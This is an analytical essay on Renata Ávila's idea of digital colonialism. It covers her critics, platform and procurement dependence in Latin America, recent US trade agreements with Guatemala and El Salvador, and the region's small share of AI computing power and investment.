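# Renata Ávila on digital colonialism and AI power in the Global South

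## Ávila's career and the meaning of digital colonialism

Renata Ávila (born 1981), who also publishes as Renata Ávila Pinto, is a Guatemalan human rights lawyer and the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation, an international non-profit that promotes open data and open access to research. Since at least 2018, Ávila has argued that a few technology companies, together with the states that host them, hold power over poorer countries that resembles that of an empire. She calls this digital colonialism. Her argument mainly concerns the Global South, the poorer and middle-income countries mostly in Latin America, Africa and Asia. It covers social media, government software, internet access and artificial intelligence (AI).

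Ávila worked in litigation before she turned to technology. According to a biography from CIS CNRS, a French research centre on the internet and society, she worked on strategic lawsuits and extradition cases. Her clients included Rigoberta Menchú, the Indigenous leader who won the 1992 Nobel Peace Prize, and other Indigenous victims of genocide in Guatemala. She later represented Julian Assange and WikiLeaks, the publisher of leaked government documents. She draws on WikiLeaks' experience in *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism?* (2018), an article for the human rights journal *Sur*, where she cites the decision of Visa, MasterCard, PayPal and others to block payments to WikiLeaks to show that private companies bend to political pressure.

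The World Economic Forum's older profile, *Renata Avila*, records that Ávila and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, led a campaign for human rights online from 2013 to 2015. It ran in roughly seventy countries (her biographies give slightly different counts) under the World Wide Web Foundation. Ávila then directed Fundación Ciudadanía Inteligente, which uses technology to strengthen Latin American democracies. The Open Knowledge Foundation appointed her CEO from 4 October 2021. In the announcement, reprinted in Price's *Renata Avila Appointed New CEO of the Open Knowledge Foundation* (2021), she warned that unless everyone has the skills to use open data, it "is just an enabler of the powerful". She was still CEO in November 2026, according to the foundation's newsletter, *A shift in how knowledge is shared* (2026). Ávila writes as an advocate, mostly in interviews and policy essays,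 and her concept of digital colonialism took shape there rather than in academic theory.

### The definition and its parts

In a 2018 interview with the Internet Health Report, a Mozilla Foundation publication, Ávila defined digital colonialism as a new use of "quasi-imperial power" over a very large number of people without their explicit consent. She said that such a dominant power appears in rules, designs, languages, cultures and belief systems.

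Ávila said that older empires controlled trade routes, oceans, railways and precious metals, while the new "technology empires" control data and computing power, meaning the chips and data centres that today also train and run AI models. She deliberately uses the term for both companies and states. The *Sur* article describes public and private actors who pursue joint ventures, most of them in a single jurisdiction, the United States. But it also describes a race between American and Chinese companies for the markets of developing countries, with Europe behind. "Against Digital Colonialism", her essay in *Platforming Equality* (2020), a collection from the British think tank Autonomy, restates the definition and puts China beside the United States. She had already named both countries in 2018, so the essay mainly changed her emphasis.

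This power extends over whole populations and their governments. In Ávila's view, a ministry that runs on foreign software and stores its files in foreign data centres is as exposed as a teenager with a Facebook account. She also includes people who are still offline, whom she calls "the disputed territory of tech empires", because the first company to connect them may keep them as users.

Digital colonialism works through control of data and of the infrastructure that carries and processes it. Ávila often uses the term *data extractivism*, by analogy with mining, for taking data from people or countries on terms that leave most of the benefit elsewhere. Ownership of cables and servers, a supply of skilled engineers, plentiful investment capital and international trade rules all reinforce the advantage of the companies that take the data.

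In the interview, Ávila illustrates the issue of consent with an experiment that Facebook ran in Sri Lanka, Bolivia, Slovakia, Serbia, Guatemala and Cambodia at the end of 2017. The company changed its news feed, and visits to the pages of publications and organisations fell at once. "Users were never asked," Ávila said. It is a good example, though it does not quite fit a division between North and South, because Slovakia and Serbia are in Europe and Slovakia belongs to the European Union. The common factor was that none of the six countries had any say over the platform.

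Digital colonialism, in Ávila's sense, is the power that dominant companies and states exercise over other populations, without their consent, by controlling data, infrastructure and computing power. She has not always used the term so firmly. The title of the *Sur* article is a question, and in it she describes a digital domination "close to colonialism". "Quasi-imperial" is a similar hedge.

When the interviewer asked how to resist digital colonialism, Ávila answered that the task was to end it, through reform in the spirit of antitrust law, a renewed commons of knowledge and data, and publicly funded AI. The goal is *digital sovereignty*, a country's or community's ability to control the technology and data it depends on. An frequent obstacle is *lock-in*, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays. *Free software*, which anyone may use, study, change and redistribute,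 is one way to escape it. *Digital commons* are data, software or knowledge that a community shares and governs together. *Digital public infrastructure* means the shared systems that public services run on, such as digital identity, data exchange and payments (Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, is a well-known example). The closest equivalent to free software in AI is the *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters others can download and run themselves.

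### Kwet, Couldry and Mejias

Other writers besides Ávila use the phrase, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Michael Kwet used it as the title of a 2019 article in *Race & Class*, a case study of South Africa. In the abstract, which Statewatch reproduced, Kwet argues that American multinationals exercise control at the "architecture level" of the digital world, meaning software, hardware and network connectivity, and that this leads to other kinds of domination. Kwet's essay for the Transnational Institute's *Digital colonialism* adds an unequal division of labour, in which the dominant powers own the infrastructure and the knowledge and the South is permanently dependent.

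Kwet's theory is about ownership, and consent plays little part in it. A South African school could fully understand its contract for American software, be delighted with the product, and still belong to what Kwet describes as a colonised economy. Ávila includes the absence of consent in her definition of digital colonialism, so she has to answer the objection that people chose these services and like them, which Kwet can largely ignore. The two also differ over China. Kwet concentrates on the United States and has defended that choice by arguing that its companies have far greater global force.

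Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias prefer the term *data colonialism*, which they define as an emerging social order for "the appropriation of human life" through digital data (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2022) argue that European powers first seized land, resources and labour, and that the proceeds fuelled industrial capitalism. Companies now seize the record of everyday life, they argue, and this may lay the ground for a further stage of capitalism. They intend the term as an explanation, where others had used it as a metaphor, and they apply it to people in Europe, North America and China as well as in former colonies. They say that Ávila describes dependency, political influence, surveillance and the extraction of value in "a broad language of feudalism and colonialism". That is a fair description, since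 her account has less historical theory behind it than theirs, but she pays closer attention to the relation between a powerful country and a weaker one.

### The dispute over the word

In *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, Segura and Waisbord (2019), two scholars of Latin American media, object to describing the power of technology companies as colonialism. They argue that colonialism is "unthinkable without violence", meaning the physical takeover of lands and peoples. In their view, technology companies extract value by insidious means but have no standing armies or slaves. Couldry and Mejias had compared digital platforms' terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, the declaration by which the Spanish empire demanded the submission of Indigenous peoples. Segura and Waisbord think this comparison goes too far because people can accept or decline a company's terms, but they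 had no such choice about religious conversion.

They also argue on economic grounds that a system meant to extract data from everybody would have connected the poor much sooner. In 2015 only 54.4 per cent of Latin Americans used the internet, and the growth in access had gone mainly to better-off groups. They conclude that digital capitalism targets some populations and leaves out the rest. In their view, "data extractivism" describes this accurately, and the colonial comparison is unnecessary.

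Segura and Waisbord were answering Couldry and Mejias, among others, rather than Ávila. Their point about violence applies less to her because she uses qualified terms such as "quasi-imperial", which already imply a difference from empire. Ávila also notes that by 2018 Facebook, Google, SpaceX and OneWeb were racing to connect people who had been offline, which partly answers the economic point. Companies evidently wanted to reach those populations once the cost of doing so fell, though that does not explain why they had waited.

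Other writers insist that the term is literal, as Alejandro Mayoral Baños does in "Data colonialism is not a metaphor", his chapter in *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023). The dispute may matter less for Ávila's purposes than its intensity suggests, because antitrust reform, public AI and a data commons would all make sense as responses to monopoly alone. Calling the problem colonial adds the claim that one people governs part of another's life from abroad, and that claim needs its own evidence.

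### Are willing users colonised?

The interviewer from the Internet Health Report asked Ávila why she described people's relationship with platforms like Facebook so negatively if they are happy there. Her answer focused on the power a company gains over its users collectively, not on each user's satisfaction. A central company that monitors and mediates everyone's communications can make collective behaviour predictable, and trade-secret law lets it keep that knowledge to itself. She said that freedom and democracy are at stake and that users receive "few benefits in return".

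The first part of this reply is sound. A user who accepts Facebook's terms agrees only for their own account. That agreement cannot authorise the company to predict how the user's neighbours will behave, or to decide how much news reaches a whole country, as Facebook did in the 2017 experiment.

The claim about benefits is much weaker, and Ávila undercut it a moment later. She said that many people in Guatemala have no other way to get information from beyond their villages. If "the connected and privileged" campaign against free connectivity, those people may lose their link to the wider world, at least for a time. She called this an ethical dilemma, which it is only because the service is worth something to the people who use it. Her objection that a handful of websites amounts to an information diet of "mere subsistence" is a complaint about a poor bargain, which people can knowingly accept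 when the alternative is nothing.

Ávila also replies by questioning the quality of the consent. Her *Sur* article points out that a single corporation often supplies a new user's first experience of the internet, with device, software and limited content in one package. Long private agreements then give the company full access to the user's data, often in countries with weak privacy law or none. "We were promised an open Internet – and it was a trap," she said in *Renata Ávila*, an interview published by the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona. Consent does not count for much when people have few alternatives and are given a misleading description. Still, surveys would be needed to establish how far users in Guatemala misunderstood the exchange and whether they would refuse it if they understood it, because the wording of contracts cannot settle either question.

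Ávila's points about monitoring, prediction and trade secrets apply equally to a Facebook user in Ohio, a difficulty the interviewer did not raise. Couldry and Mejias can accept this because their concept of data colonialism includes Americans. Ávila, however, is writing about powerful and weaker countries, so she needs a political difference between Ohio and Guatemala. Guatemalans, unlike Ohioans, have no vote for the legislature that can regulate the company. Ávila does not make this argument in the interview, but her *Sur* article provides the basis for it. Most of what anyone needs to connect to the internet, she writes there, falls under the jurisdiction of California, and a "lawful but illegitimate" suspension of services could hit a foreign government that has no part in making the law. This asymmetry supports the colonial comparison far better than any claim that users are unhappy.

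### Domination within the South

Other critics accept that Northern companies dominate but object to how the South is portrayed. Kenzo Soares Seto (2023), a Brazilian communication scholar, argues in *Subimperialismo de dados* that writers on digital and data colonialism, including Kwet, see Southern countries only as sources of raw data and as customers. Seto cites Latin American companies as counterexamples. Brazil's delivery platform iFood drove Uber Eats out of the Brazilian market, Colombia's Rappi competes across the continent, and the Argentine marketplace Mercado Libre outsells Amazon in South America.

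Seto explains them with the theory of *subimperialism*, which the Brazilian economist Ruy Mauro Marini developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Industry in a dependent country relies on low wages, so its workers cannot afford much of what it makes. Its companies also cannot compete in rich countries, so they expand into weaker neighbouring markets and draw value from them, much as foreign capital does from the companies' home economy. An English version of Seto's argument, published in Bot Populi, applies the theory to data. By its figures, iFood has 250,000 workers in five countries and sends the records they generate to São Paulo, where 3,000 data scientists work on them. The data and the knowledge drawn from them accumulate in Brazil, which leaves its neighbours in roughly the position that Ávila describes for Guatemala.

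States can do the same. In *Digital Tribulations 7* (2026), an Institute of Network Cultures interview in which he appears as Kenzo Soares, Seto says that Brazilian intelligence agents spied on Paraguayan officials through their digital devices. He says Brazil wanted a stronger position in talks over tariffs from the hydroelectric plant the two countries share. Brazil was fighting American tariffs at the time. He concludes that Brazil "is not just a victim of the global North".

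Much of this case rests on one scholar's work, but others have reached similar views through different arguments. Segura and Waisbord warn against treating "the South" as having an essence, when it contains both control and resistance. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom Couldry and Mejias discuss, spoke in 2017 of a "neocolonialism pitfall", the habit of reading every unequal relation between countries as colonial, which turns former colonies into victims without agency. *Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024) proposes the region's own dependency theory, Marini's tradition, as a more nuanced guide than data colonialism.

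The regional giants are themselves dependent. An analysis in Phenomenal World (2025) found that large Latin American technology firms, including the digital bank Nubank with its 70 million customers, still run largely on infrastructure owned by companies like Google, Amazon and Alibaba. Seto agrees that such firms are subordinate, and that subimperial powers complement Northern interests more than they threaten them. Ávila's account of the top of the hierarchy therefore still holds, but the two-level picture of empires and colonies needs a middle layer.

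Ávila's definition of digital colonialism does not exclude a Southern state that turns its technical capacity on a weaker neighbour. To Paraguay, at least, the "vastly dominant power" in her definition could be in Brazil as well as in California. She partly addressed this in 2018, when she wrote that governments of middle-income countries increasingly enlist technology companies to suppress speech, but in that passage the governments are clients of foreign platforms and the victims are their own citizens. A state acting against a neighbour is a harder case for her, because she looks to national governments, alongside cities, cooperatives and communities, to end digital colonialism.

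## How countries come to depend on foreign technology companies

In the *Sur* article, Ávila argues that a small group of countries and their companies start with three advantages that most others lack. First, they own the cables, servers and data, and have the most advanced technicians and research institutions. Second, the law favours them. A small country that gives preference to domestic products risks a case in an international court for anti-competitive conduct, and patents and copyright restrict what its engineers may copy and adapt. Third, the dominant countries have money for experiments, from public funds, venture capital or public-private partnerships.

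She adds that the leading companies grew with the help of subsidies and heavy funding from one government, which also dominated the rules of international trade. Those rules now make it harder for other governments to subsidise their own industries or choose a more expensive local supplier.

Ávila's *Por una transición digital incluyente y justa, desde Latinoamérica al mundo* (2022), a working paper for Spain's Fundación Carolina and Oxfam Intermón, sorts Latin American countries into three groups by about a dozen criteria, including scientific education, research budgets, the cost of internet access and foreign investment. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay, Mexico and Colombia lead. They received a record 19 billion dollars in venture capital and other funding in 2021, most of it American, and Ávila thinks they could supply most of their own technology under a blockade, though less efficiently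 and at a higher cost. A middle group, which includes Bolivia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Venezuela, has an incomplete digital transition and mostly relies on imports. The last group is Paraguay and the rest of Central America and the Caribbean, including Guatemala, which Ávila describes as totally dependent on companies and other governments for technology.

The groups reflect countries' capacity better than their dependence. Cuba and Venezuela are in the middle group even though Ávila credits both with important advances in technological sovereignty. The leading countries buy much of their technology from the same American and Chinese companies as the others. Capacity mainly affects how well a country could cope if a supplier left.

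### Free connectivity in exchange for data

Ávila Pinto writes that in most countries neither the government nor private investors can connect remote areas as fast as the largest technology companies. A company that connects an area also chooses what people there connect with, usually a mobile phone and a small set of services. She contrasts this with One Laptop per Child, an earlier programme intended to help poor children learn to write code and build hardware, both of which are hard to do on a phone. Several countries also require buyers to register their SIM cards, so online activity can be traced to a named person. The company sells advertising and keeps the data, which is also raw material for AI. Once most of a population gets its news through one service, publishers have to use it too.

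Facebook's 2017 experiment showed how exposed those publishers were. In six countries, the company moved unpaid posts by publishers and organisations out of the main news feed and into a separate "Explore" feed, leaving the main one to friends, family and advertisements. Facebook ended the test in March 2018, after its surveys found that people were less satisfied with the divided feeds, and it acknowledged complaints that the change had made important information harder to find. The fall in visits that Ávila described in her Internet Health Report interview is evidence of both dependence and harm, since publishers lost readers through a decision they had no part in. But the test also affected people who paid for their internet access, so free access did not create the platform's power, though it may strengthen it.

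The best-known free service was Free Basics, a Facebook app that let customers of partner mobile operators open selected websites without paying for data. Global Voices, an international network of writers and digital rights researchers, examined the app in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines and published its findings in *Free Basics in Real Life* (2017). It found that the app served local languages poorly, carried many services from private American companies, and collected data on its users' activity. These findings support Ávila's description of a truncated internet that people get in exchange for their data, but they do not show that users became unable to leave.

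Ávila's dilemma over campaigns against free connectivity in Guatemala depends on how many people would be offline without it. In 2016 the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that the World Wide Web Foundation started, surveyed about 8,000 mobile users in eight countries. Of those who had used a plan with free access to particular sites, 88 per cent had been online before they used one. If the same was true in Guatemala, ending these plans would have cut off far fewer people than their advertising implied.

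Guatemala was not one of the eight countries surveyed, though, and a survey of mobile users is weak evidence about villages that, as Ávila pointed out, lack even electricity. A more useful result for her dilemma is that 82 per cent of respondents, when given a choice of restrictions, preferred access to the whole internet with a limit on time or data to unlimited access to a few sites. A government or operator could offer a small free allowance of ordinary data, and campaigners could then oppose the restricted service without asking poor people to give up their connection. Someone would still have to pay for the allowance, as the partner mobile operators did for the data used on Free Basics.

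### Public contracts and foreign servers

Governments usually become dependent through ordinary purchasing. Few companies can supply a national administration at a price it can afford, and procurement rules tend to favour the cheapest bid. According to Ávila, governments across the region therefore buy from about a dozen suppliers, often on multi-year contracts. Civil servants learn the supplier's products, sometimes on free courses designed by the supplier, which she says have become brand-loyalty programmes. Public archives and users' records move to data centres abroad. Changing supplier then means retraining staff, transferring files with difficulty and perhaps breaking a contract, which she says can lead to an international trade dispute. Officials can end up locked in even if each decision looked reasonable at the time.

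The *Sur* article says that a government faces "severe penalties" if it replaces a foreign provider with a national one that might charge less. This is odd if procurement rules favour the lowest price. The 2022 paper offers a better explanation, which is that the danger comes from ending a long contract early. A cheaper national company could still win the next tender if it can handle the old supplier's files.

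Ávila dates the turn towards private platforms to the 2010s, when governments closer to business replaced many of the left-wing governments that had promoted local technology. In 2016 Argentina, under President Mauricio Macri, adopted Facebook at Work, a private social network for organisations, as the public sector's communication platform. El Salvador gave Google its whole digital platform for public education, with compulsory use of its tools and training for teachers. During the pandemic, the Central American Integration System, an organisation of the region's governments, handed its public information channel to Facebook's parent company, Meta.

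El Salvador is the most persuasive of these examples. In a June 2020 web page that Ávila cites, the education ministry announced that 30,000 teachers had been certified in Google Classroom. A school system with that many teachers trained on one product has a strong reason to keep it, and in that ordinary sense depends on it. But schools were closed at the time, and the realistic alternative may have been no lessons at all. Ávila also concedes that privately run services sometimes work better than what they replaced. Her evidence that Salvadoran pupils were harmed is therefore thin.

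The Argentine example mostly shows that the government used a foreign product. It also illustrates a more ordinary danger than political pressure, which is that a company can discontinue its product. Meta announced in 2024 that it would close the service, by then called Workplace, so any organisation that still relied on it had to move.

The *Sur* article gives another case of a discontinued product, but with the wrong date. It says Microsoft announced on 14 April 2008 that it would stop security updates for Windows XP, and that this left thousands of state systems vulnerable, including the border entry system of a Latin American country. Microsoft ended public support on 8 April 2014. The notes to the Portuguese edition, Ávila Pinto's *Soberania digital ou colonialismo digital* (2018), cite only an undated Microsoft page for the announcement and do not identify the country.

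The correct date also points to poor planning by governments, because Microsoft had published its timetable years before 2014 and some border controls were supposedly still running on Windows XP that year. Ávila allows for this by blaming the absence of public policy as well as the foreign supplier. Still, anyone who had not switched in time depended on Microsoft, because only Microsoft could issue official fixes for its code. The border story remains unverified, and Ávila uses it as an example of exposure to attack without claiming that anyone exploited the weakness.

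#### Foreign jurisdiction and suspension of service

When public data is stored in another country, that country's law applies to it, and its courts and agencies may be able to obtain it. Having powerful computers does not remove this problem. Petrobras, Brazil's state-owned oil company, runs the most powerful supercomputers in the Global South, but its strategic oil data is on North American servers, according to the Institute of Network Cultures. Brazil had been warned of the risk in 2013, when the *Guardian* reported accusations that the US National Security Agency had spied on Petrobras, a report cited in the Portuguese edition's notes. These facts don't prove that American officials have used the servers to read the company's data, but they make the risk hard to dismiss.

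Ávila warned in 2018 that companies under American jurisdiction could lawfully cut off service to a foreign government. Cuba is the clearest evidence for this. The US embargo restricts the country's access to software licences and security updates, which is partly why it developed its own operating system, Nova. Venezuela nearly became another case in October 2019, when Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, announced that it would deactivate every account in the country to comply with US sanctions. Adobe reversed the decision that month after the US government gave it a licence.

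Both governments were already in open conflict with the United States. A general suspension is unlikely for a friendly government like Guatemala's, and Ávila's evidence shows only a risk. The risk is still serious, because a state uses the systems she describes every day and could not replace them in a few weeks. The possibility of a suspension may also influence governments that never experience one, though this is difficult to document.

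### Trade agreements

Unlike a contract that a government can let expire, a trade agreement can restrict what later governments may do. In the *Sur* article, Ávila expected three proposed treaties to tighten the limits on local preference and privacy law, "with little possibility of reversal". They were the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) and the Trade in Services Agreement (TISA). None of them took effect in the form she expected. The United States withdrew from the TPP in January 2017, more than a year before her article appeared, and the remaining eleven countries signed a revised version in March 2018. Talks on the other two stalled in 2016. Her sources on the TPP dated from 2015, so the passage was out of date when *Sur* published it.

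She was right about the direction, however. Her 2022 paper describes agreements that require Mexico and Chile to allow free flows of data and to treat foreign digital products equally. The agreements also stop them from forcing companies to keep computing equipment in the country. In CAFTA-DR, their free trade agreement with the United States, the Central American states had already accepted intellectual property rules stricter than the World Trade Organization's minimum. Ávila usually names China together with the United States, but China had trade agreements only with Costa Rica, Chile and Peru, and she found little sign that it wanted to shape domestic law through them.

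The newest agreements go further. In November 2025 the United States announced trade frameworks with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. RegFollower (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that all four governments agreed not to impose digital services taxes on American companies. These taxes usually apply to the revenue that large online companies earn from a country's users. The White House's *Joint Statement on Framework for United States-Guatemala Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) also lists a commitment to the free transfer of data "across trusted borders".

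Guatemala signed the full agreement on 30 January 2026. The text, available in the World Trade Institute's *Guatemala* (2026), prohibits digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". A tax on every large platform would be neutral in law, but the US government could object that nearly all the companies paying it were American. Guatemala must also let business data cross "trusted borders", a term the article does not define, and must not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. It cannot require American companies to hand over source code, or to use or favour a particular technology, as a condition of doing business there.

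Ávila's 2022 paper listed ten aims of the new generation of trade agreements and the damage each might do in what she called a dystopian scenario. The Guatemalan agreement contains versions of at least five: free data flows, limits on access to source code, limits on digital taxes, a ban on digital customs duties, and equal treatment for foreign digital products. Some are milder than she feared. She warned that source code rules could prevent checks for discrimination and security flaws, but Guatemalan regulators and courts can still demand code for a specific investigation. The agreement's article on technology preferences concerns conditions for entering the market, so it does not clearly stop a ministry from choosing free software for its own offices.

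The World Trade Institute's *El Salvador* (2026) shows that El Salvador's agreement, signed a day earlier, has nearly the same digital articles. But Guatemala accepted an additional clause that lets the United States terminate the deal and restore its earlier tariff if Guatemala makes a new digital trade agreement with "certain countries", which the text does not name. Guatemala must also exclude suppliers from many countries that lack a suitable trade agreement when it awards central government contracts covered by its procurement treaties. Chinese suppliers are the obvious candidates for exclusion, since Guatemala recognises Taiwan and has no such agreement with Beijing. Ávila reported in 2022 that Huawei had provided donations and cooperation for Guatemala's 5G network. Under the new rule, the government would have fewer competing foreign suppliers to bargain with.

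El Salvador made a different concession on privacy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *El Salvador and United States adopted Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, it must recognise American data protection as adequate for transfers. The European Union also decides whether other countries' privacy laws are adequate, a power Ávila called "undeniably colonial" in her 2022 paper. By that standard the Salvadoran clause is worse, because El Salvador has promised the result in advance, while the EU at least examines the other country's law before it decides.

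These obligations are the strongest evidence of constraint in Ávila's account of dependence, because anyone can read them. They are also very uneven. Every duty in the digital section of the Guatemalan agreement falls on Guatemala. Its government consented in return for a revised tariff, so the agreement does not fit neatly within a definition of digital colonialism that requires the absence of consent. But Guatemala was bargaining for relief from a tariff the United States had imposed in April 2025.

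That pressure changed form soon after the signing. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the "reciprocal" tariffs did not allow the president to impose tariffs, as the law firm McCarter & English explains in *The US Supreme Court Decided That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. The threat to restore Guatemala's old rate therefore lost its legal basis within a month, but the United States had other ways to impose tariffs. In July, Lopez (2026) reported in *Guatemala's US Trade Deal Hangs on a July Tariff Deadline* that temporary tariffs were due to lapse late that month and that the United States was considering a new duty over forced-labour rules.

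Guatemala continued preparing to comply with its trade agreement with the United States. In September its economy ministry counted 145 actions in progress and 101 pending, according to Herrera's *Guatemala avanza en 145 acciones del Acuerdo de Aranceles; 101 están pendientes* (2026), and officials expected to report to Washington in October or November. Prensa Libre reported in *Guatemala debe reformar 20 leyes para cumplir acuerdo comercial con EE. UU* (2026) that business groups were still calling for the reform of twenty laws at the end of October. The agreement covers food, medicines, labour and much else, so only some of this work concerns technology.

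Evidence of harm would have to be more specific, such as a digital tax that Guatemala wanted but abandoned, or a privacy rule that it weakened to satisfy the United States. Guatemala can leave the agreement on ninety days' notice, but its exporters would then face whatever tariff the United States chose to impose. Even a government with no interest in digital trade therefore has a reason to keep the digital clauses.

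## Artificial intelligence and the concentration of power

Ávila is concerned with trade rules that keep data moving across borders partly because of what companies can build with that data. In her argument, companies gather data from all over the world, combine it with computing power and expertise that exist in only a few places, and turn it into AI systems, which they then sell back to the countries that supplied the data. Ávila states every step except the sale, which readers have to infer from her other statements.

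### From data to AI systems

In the *Sur* article, Ávila Pinto writes that user data is "the basic raw material for machine learning and artificial intelligence" once companies combine it with sophisticated algorithms and computing power, which a few conglomerates control. By this account, a country could keep all its data at home and still have no AI industry, because it would lack the chips and engineers to use the data.

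In her 2022 paper, Ávila also imagines Latin America as a testing ground where technology companies try out new products and extract local data to train their global AI systems. This is a warning about the future, so it is weaker evidence than a description of current practice. She also describes the region's public sector as an important customer of the same companies. Together, these points imply that governments may pay for systems that their own citizens' data helped to build.

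Other critics say this outright. In an interview that the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published in February 2026, the journalist Karen Hao warned against companies "taking the data and trying to sell it back" to communities. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Enhancing Data Governance in Public Sector* (2025) workshop, the law professor Luca Belli said that a handful of corporations were "Hoovering all data from global south" and giving back little. Proving this would require tracing data from, say, Guatemala into a product later sold there, which is difficult because AI companies rarely publish full details of their training data.

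### The dystopian scenario of 2022

In her 2022 paper, Ávila describes the harms she fears in a seven-part dystopian scenario, which she pairs with a utopian one. She wrote the dystopian scenario before the Brazilian election of October 2022, and so before ChatGPT came out that November. Most of the AI in it is used to sort, score or monitor people.

The scenario begins with more and more people depending on digital platforms for work. The platforms watch them closely and offer no stable income, and the state bears the cost of the health problems that follow. The platforms do not share the data they collect. This gives them an advantage over local companies that obey labour law, and many small businesses close.

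Poor people who need social programmes must accept intense monitoring by AI systems and have no effective way to challenge an unjust decision. Even those without an internet connection live among sensors that record them. Governments, supported by richer countries and the large social networks, turn to what Ávila calls digital authoritarianism. Police and armies combine biometric identification, voice monitoring and drones, some of them lethal. Experiments in mass persuasion are meant to stop protests before they grow.

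In the rest of the scenario, lithium mining damages water supplies, corporate lobbyists write the laws, and rivalry between China and the United States splits the region. Farmers can no longer repair their own machines. Nearly all small businesses depend on two or three technology companies for everything from maps to payments, and algorithms discriminate against women, who can't afford to challenge closed systems in court.

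Ávila was giving a warning rather than a forecast, but some parts have held up better than others. She imagined the region copying El Salvador's bitcoin project, but in January 2025 El Salvador itself dropped the requirement that businesses accept bitcoin. Her passages on surveillance had a firmer basis from the start, because by 2022 journalists had already reported that authorities from Mexico to Brazil were using surveillance technology to suppress protests and spy on judges, reporters and political opponents.

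In those cases the immediate wrongdoer was a Latin American state, often using tools from European or Israeli companies. Digital sovereignty alone would not prevent such abuses, and a government that built its own surveillance system could keep it just as secret. Ávila's objection to closed systems, which human rights defenders cannot inspect, is therefore more useful here than her objection to foreign ones. Seto's example of iFood similarly complicates the passage on platform work, because it shows that a Brazilian company can run such a platform too.

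The dangers in Ávila's scenario come from people who successfully use AI systems against other people. None of the seven parts involves an AI system that escapes human control. When Ávila writes that Latin America has lost control of its digital future, she means that foreign companies have gained it. The scenario does not show whether she shares the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by acting against its makers' wishes.

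### Ávila's statements in 2025 and 2026

Ávila's more recent statements are mostly about who collects data and who writes the rules for it. In the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Why am I dedicating time to the UNCTAD Working Group* (2025), she explained why she had joined two United Nations working groups, one on data governance and one on safeguards for digital public infrastructure. She wanted to break up data monopolies and complained that the word "openness" was "being abused to mask extractive businesses". She also warned that digital identity and payment systems could entrench "exclusion, corruption and control" if governments designed them in secret.

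That September she joined an online discussion of the data governance group's progress, recorded in Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025). She said existing gains in data protection "are not as resilient and not as permanent as we thought". Four months later El Salvador signed a commitment to recognise American data protection as adequate, which is a good example of what worried her. She also pointed out that developing countries had the most at stake in the group's work but were the least able to follow its many separate processes.

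According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, Ávila gave a keynote to 2,000 developers in India at AI Days 2025. The university IIIT Hyderabad and the free software group Swecha organised the event around "people-centric AI". In its review of 2025, the foundation refers to the "noise surrounding the AI bubble" but also describes its own AI projects.

By May 2026 Ávila was worried about a new source of data, consumer headsets that record signals from the brain. The Open Knowledge Foundation's newsletter (2026) reported that she, Burcu Kilic and Solana Larsen had written about the headsets and warned of "a massive deployment of devices that aim to capture people's most intimate data". The three had planned to demonstrate them at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, before it was cancelled. The newsletter also announced that Ávila would speak the next day in a Barcelona debate called "Resistance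 to Digital Colonialism", so the term was still attached to her work eight years after the *Sur* article.

### Latin America's share of AI

Current figures support the part of the chain that concerns computing power and expertise. In *Hacia una mirada de la (in)madurez de la inteligencia artificial*, Molina-Bailon and Mazziero draw on the Latin American AI Index for 2025, which the UN's regional economic commission and Chile's national AI centre compile. Latin America has 8.8 per cent of the world's people and 11 per cent of its internet users, but makes 14 per cent of visits to leading AI tools. It produces 6.6 per cent of the world's economic output but receives 1.12 per cent of AI investment, about a sixth of its share of output. The leading models that the paper gives as examples all come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

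Brazil has more than 90 per cent of Latin America's computing capacity, but a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* said it has only 1 per cent of the world's data centres and 0.2 per cent of the world's computing power. If the 90 per cent and 0.2 per cent figures measure the same kind of capacity, which is uncertain, all of Latin America has less than a quarter of one per cent of the world's total.

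Expertise is scarce too. Eleven of the nineteen countries in the index have no doctoral programme in AI.

New data centres may not change who has control. Amazon's cloud division committed 5 billion dollars to Querétaro in Mexico in January 2025, and Microsoft is investing 2.7 billion in São Paulo between 2024 and 2027. These projects will raise the share of computing power located in Latin America, but American companies will own them. Molina-Bailon and Mazziero note that companies based outside the region already own most of the data centres it uses for AI.

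Even inequality on this scale does not show that taking Latin America's data caused it. Many visits to AI tools are free, so heavy use does not mean heavy spending. Low investment may also have domestic causes. The director of the index said that countries in the region had plenty of interest in AI but "no sense of urgency", and Ávila herself blames governments for neglecting research and letting talented people leave.

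A US plan to ration advanced AI chips is better evidence of power over other countries, because it would have let one government set how much computing power most of the world could buy. The Commerce Department announced the plan on 13 January 2025. According to the magazine América Latina en Movimiento, close allies would have faced few obstacles, most countries would have had limits and licensing requirements, and adversaries would have received nothing. No Latin American country was among the eighteen favoured allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, just before countries had to comply.

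### What language models learn from

Ávila's 2018 account fits advertising better than it fits language models. An advertising company records what people click on, where they go and whom they know, and uses this to predict what they will buy. Language models learn largely from published text, such as websites, books and computer code, so a Guatemalan villager's activity on Facebook probably contributed little to ChatGPT.

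Text published in Latin America also seems to make up a small part of the training data. Molina-Bailon and Mazziero report that about 4 per cent of the data used to train leading models is in Spanish and about 2 per cent is in Portuguese, and some of that must come from Spain and Portugal. On those figures, developers could probably have left out everything written in Latin America and still built models that worked well in English.

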